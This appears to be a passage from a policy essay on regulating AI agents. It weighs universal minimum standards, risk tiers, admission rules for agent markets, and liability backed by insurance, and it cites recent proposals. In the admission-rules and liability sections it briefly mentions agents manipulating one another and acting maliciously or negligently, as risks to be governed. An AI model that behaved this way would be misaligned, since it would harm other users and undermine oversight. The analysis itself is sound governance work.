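| Tiers by reach or access | Agents that could do more damage | Governments | Many harmless agents can be dangerous together |
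| Admission rules | Agents that want to enter | The operator of the road, market or platform | Some environments have no operator |
| Liability with insurance | Owners and developers who may have to pay for harm | Courts and insurers | It can be impossible to trace harm to one agent |

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to proposing a universal minimum, since they want all markets for AI agents to meet basic safety standards. But they mean markets with monitored connections to the outside world, and most agents today don't work in such markets. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a more sweeping 2025 proposal called ETHOS, which combines a global register of agents with changing risk classes and compulsory insurance.

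A minimum standard covering everything from calendar assistants to trading agents would have to be low. A single level is rarely right because, under Varian's condition, the best level of care rises with the losses at stake and falls with the cost of effort. A universal rule is best suited to precautions that take little effort, such as a working stop control and a way to receive security updates.

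Tiers allow stricter requirements where failure would do more damage. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators set security standards for groups of agents in safety-critical fields and hold organisations responsible if they deploy insecure ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a possible basis for the tiers by treating expected harm as the product of the chance of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and how far an error spreads. The agent in the paper's example places forty bad orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk who misreads a page places one.

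An agent's tier also has to change when its permissions change. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that risks often appear when people give an agent new abilities or use it in a new setting, which may have little to do with its original purpose. A program that only reads e-mail should move to a higher tier when its owner lets it make payments.

The more serious problem with tiers is that they can miss the combined risk from many minor agents. A system that classified devices one at a time would have put every camera in the Mirai botnet in the lowest tier. A measure of reach should therefore count the copies that share a design and could fail together.

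Admission rules let the operator of an environment decide which agents may enter. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes separate markets for registered and certified agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) describes how users could tell their agents to deal only with others that have suitable credentials. Clearinghouses would prevent agents from manipulating one another and help people whose agents had suffered misconduct. In finance, Seers reported that Breeden's speech signalled a need for rules specifically for AI agents.

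Admission rules reach foreign agents and can change quickly, but they give the operator a great deal of power. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that whoever runs the main register of agents' identities may control access to much of the market. Without a central authority, however, few want to join a register first, because it is of little use until many have joined. A government could limit the operator's power by publishing the conditions for entry and giving rejected developers a right to appeal.

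Liability leaves people free to choose their own precautions. *Governing AI Agents* proposes holding companies liable for how they design, deploy and supervise agents, much as employers can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising employees. But in a cascade, every agent may have worked as intended. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that some harms are visible only in statistics about a whole population, so no single victim can prove a case. Even when the cause is clear, a small developer may be unable to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that owners deposit money before their agents take on high-risk tasks and lose it if the agents act maliciously or negligently.

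Insurance could help liability prevent accidents. Tomašev and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. Agents refused cover would then be kept out of markets that require insurance. Insurance against a company's own losses would not have this effect. Kunreuther and Heal observed that an insurer usually pays for its customer's losses whoever caused them, so it has little reason to reward the customer for protecting others. An insurer would have that reason if it covered everyone, or if it had to pay for the harm its customers' agents did to others.

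Insurers also need to know how much harm to expect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses from records of how agents behave and how many customers they affect. There have been few incidents so far, and a shared flaw could lead thousands of customers to claim on the same day, so governments might have to cover the largest losses.

Liability still requires someone to decide what agents must do, because under Varian's negligence rule a court has to know what level of care to expect. Judges have few earlier cases about AI agents to guide them, so a legal minimum would give them a starting point. But if meeting that minimum automatically protected a company from liability, the company would have little reason to fix dangers the standard missed.
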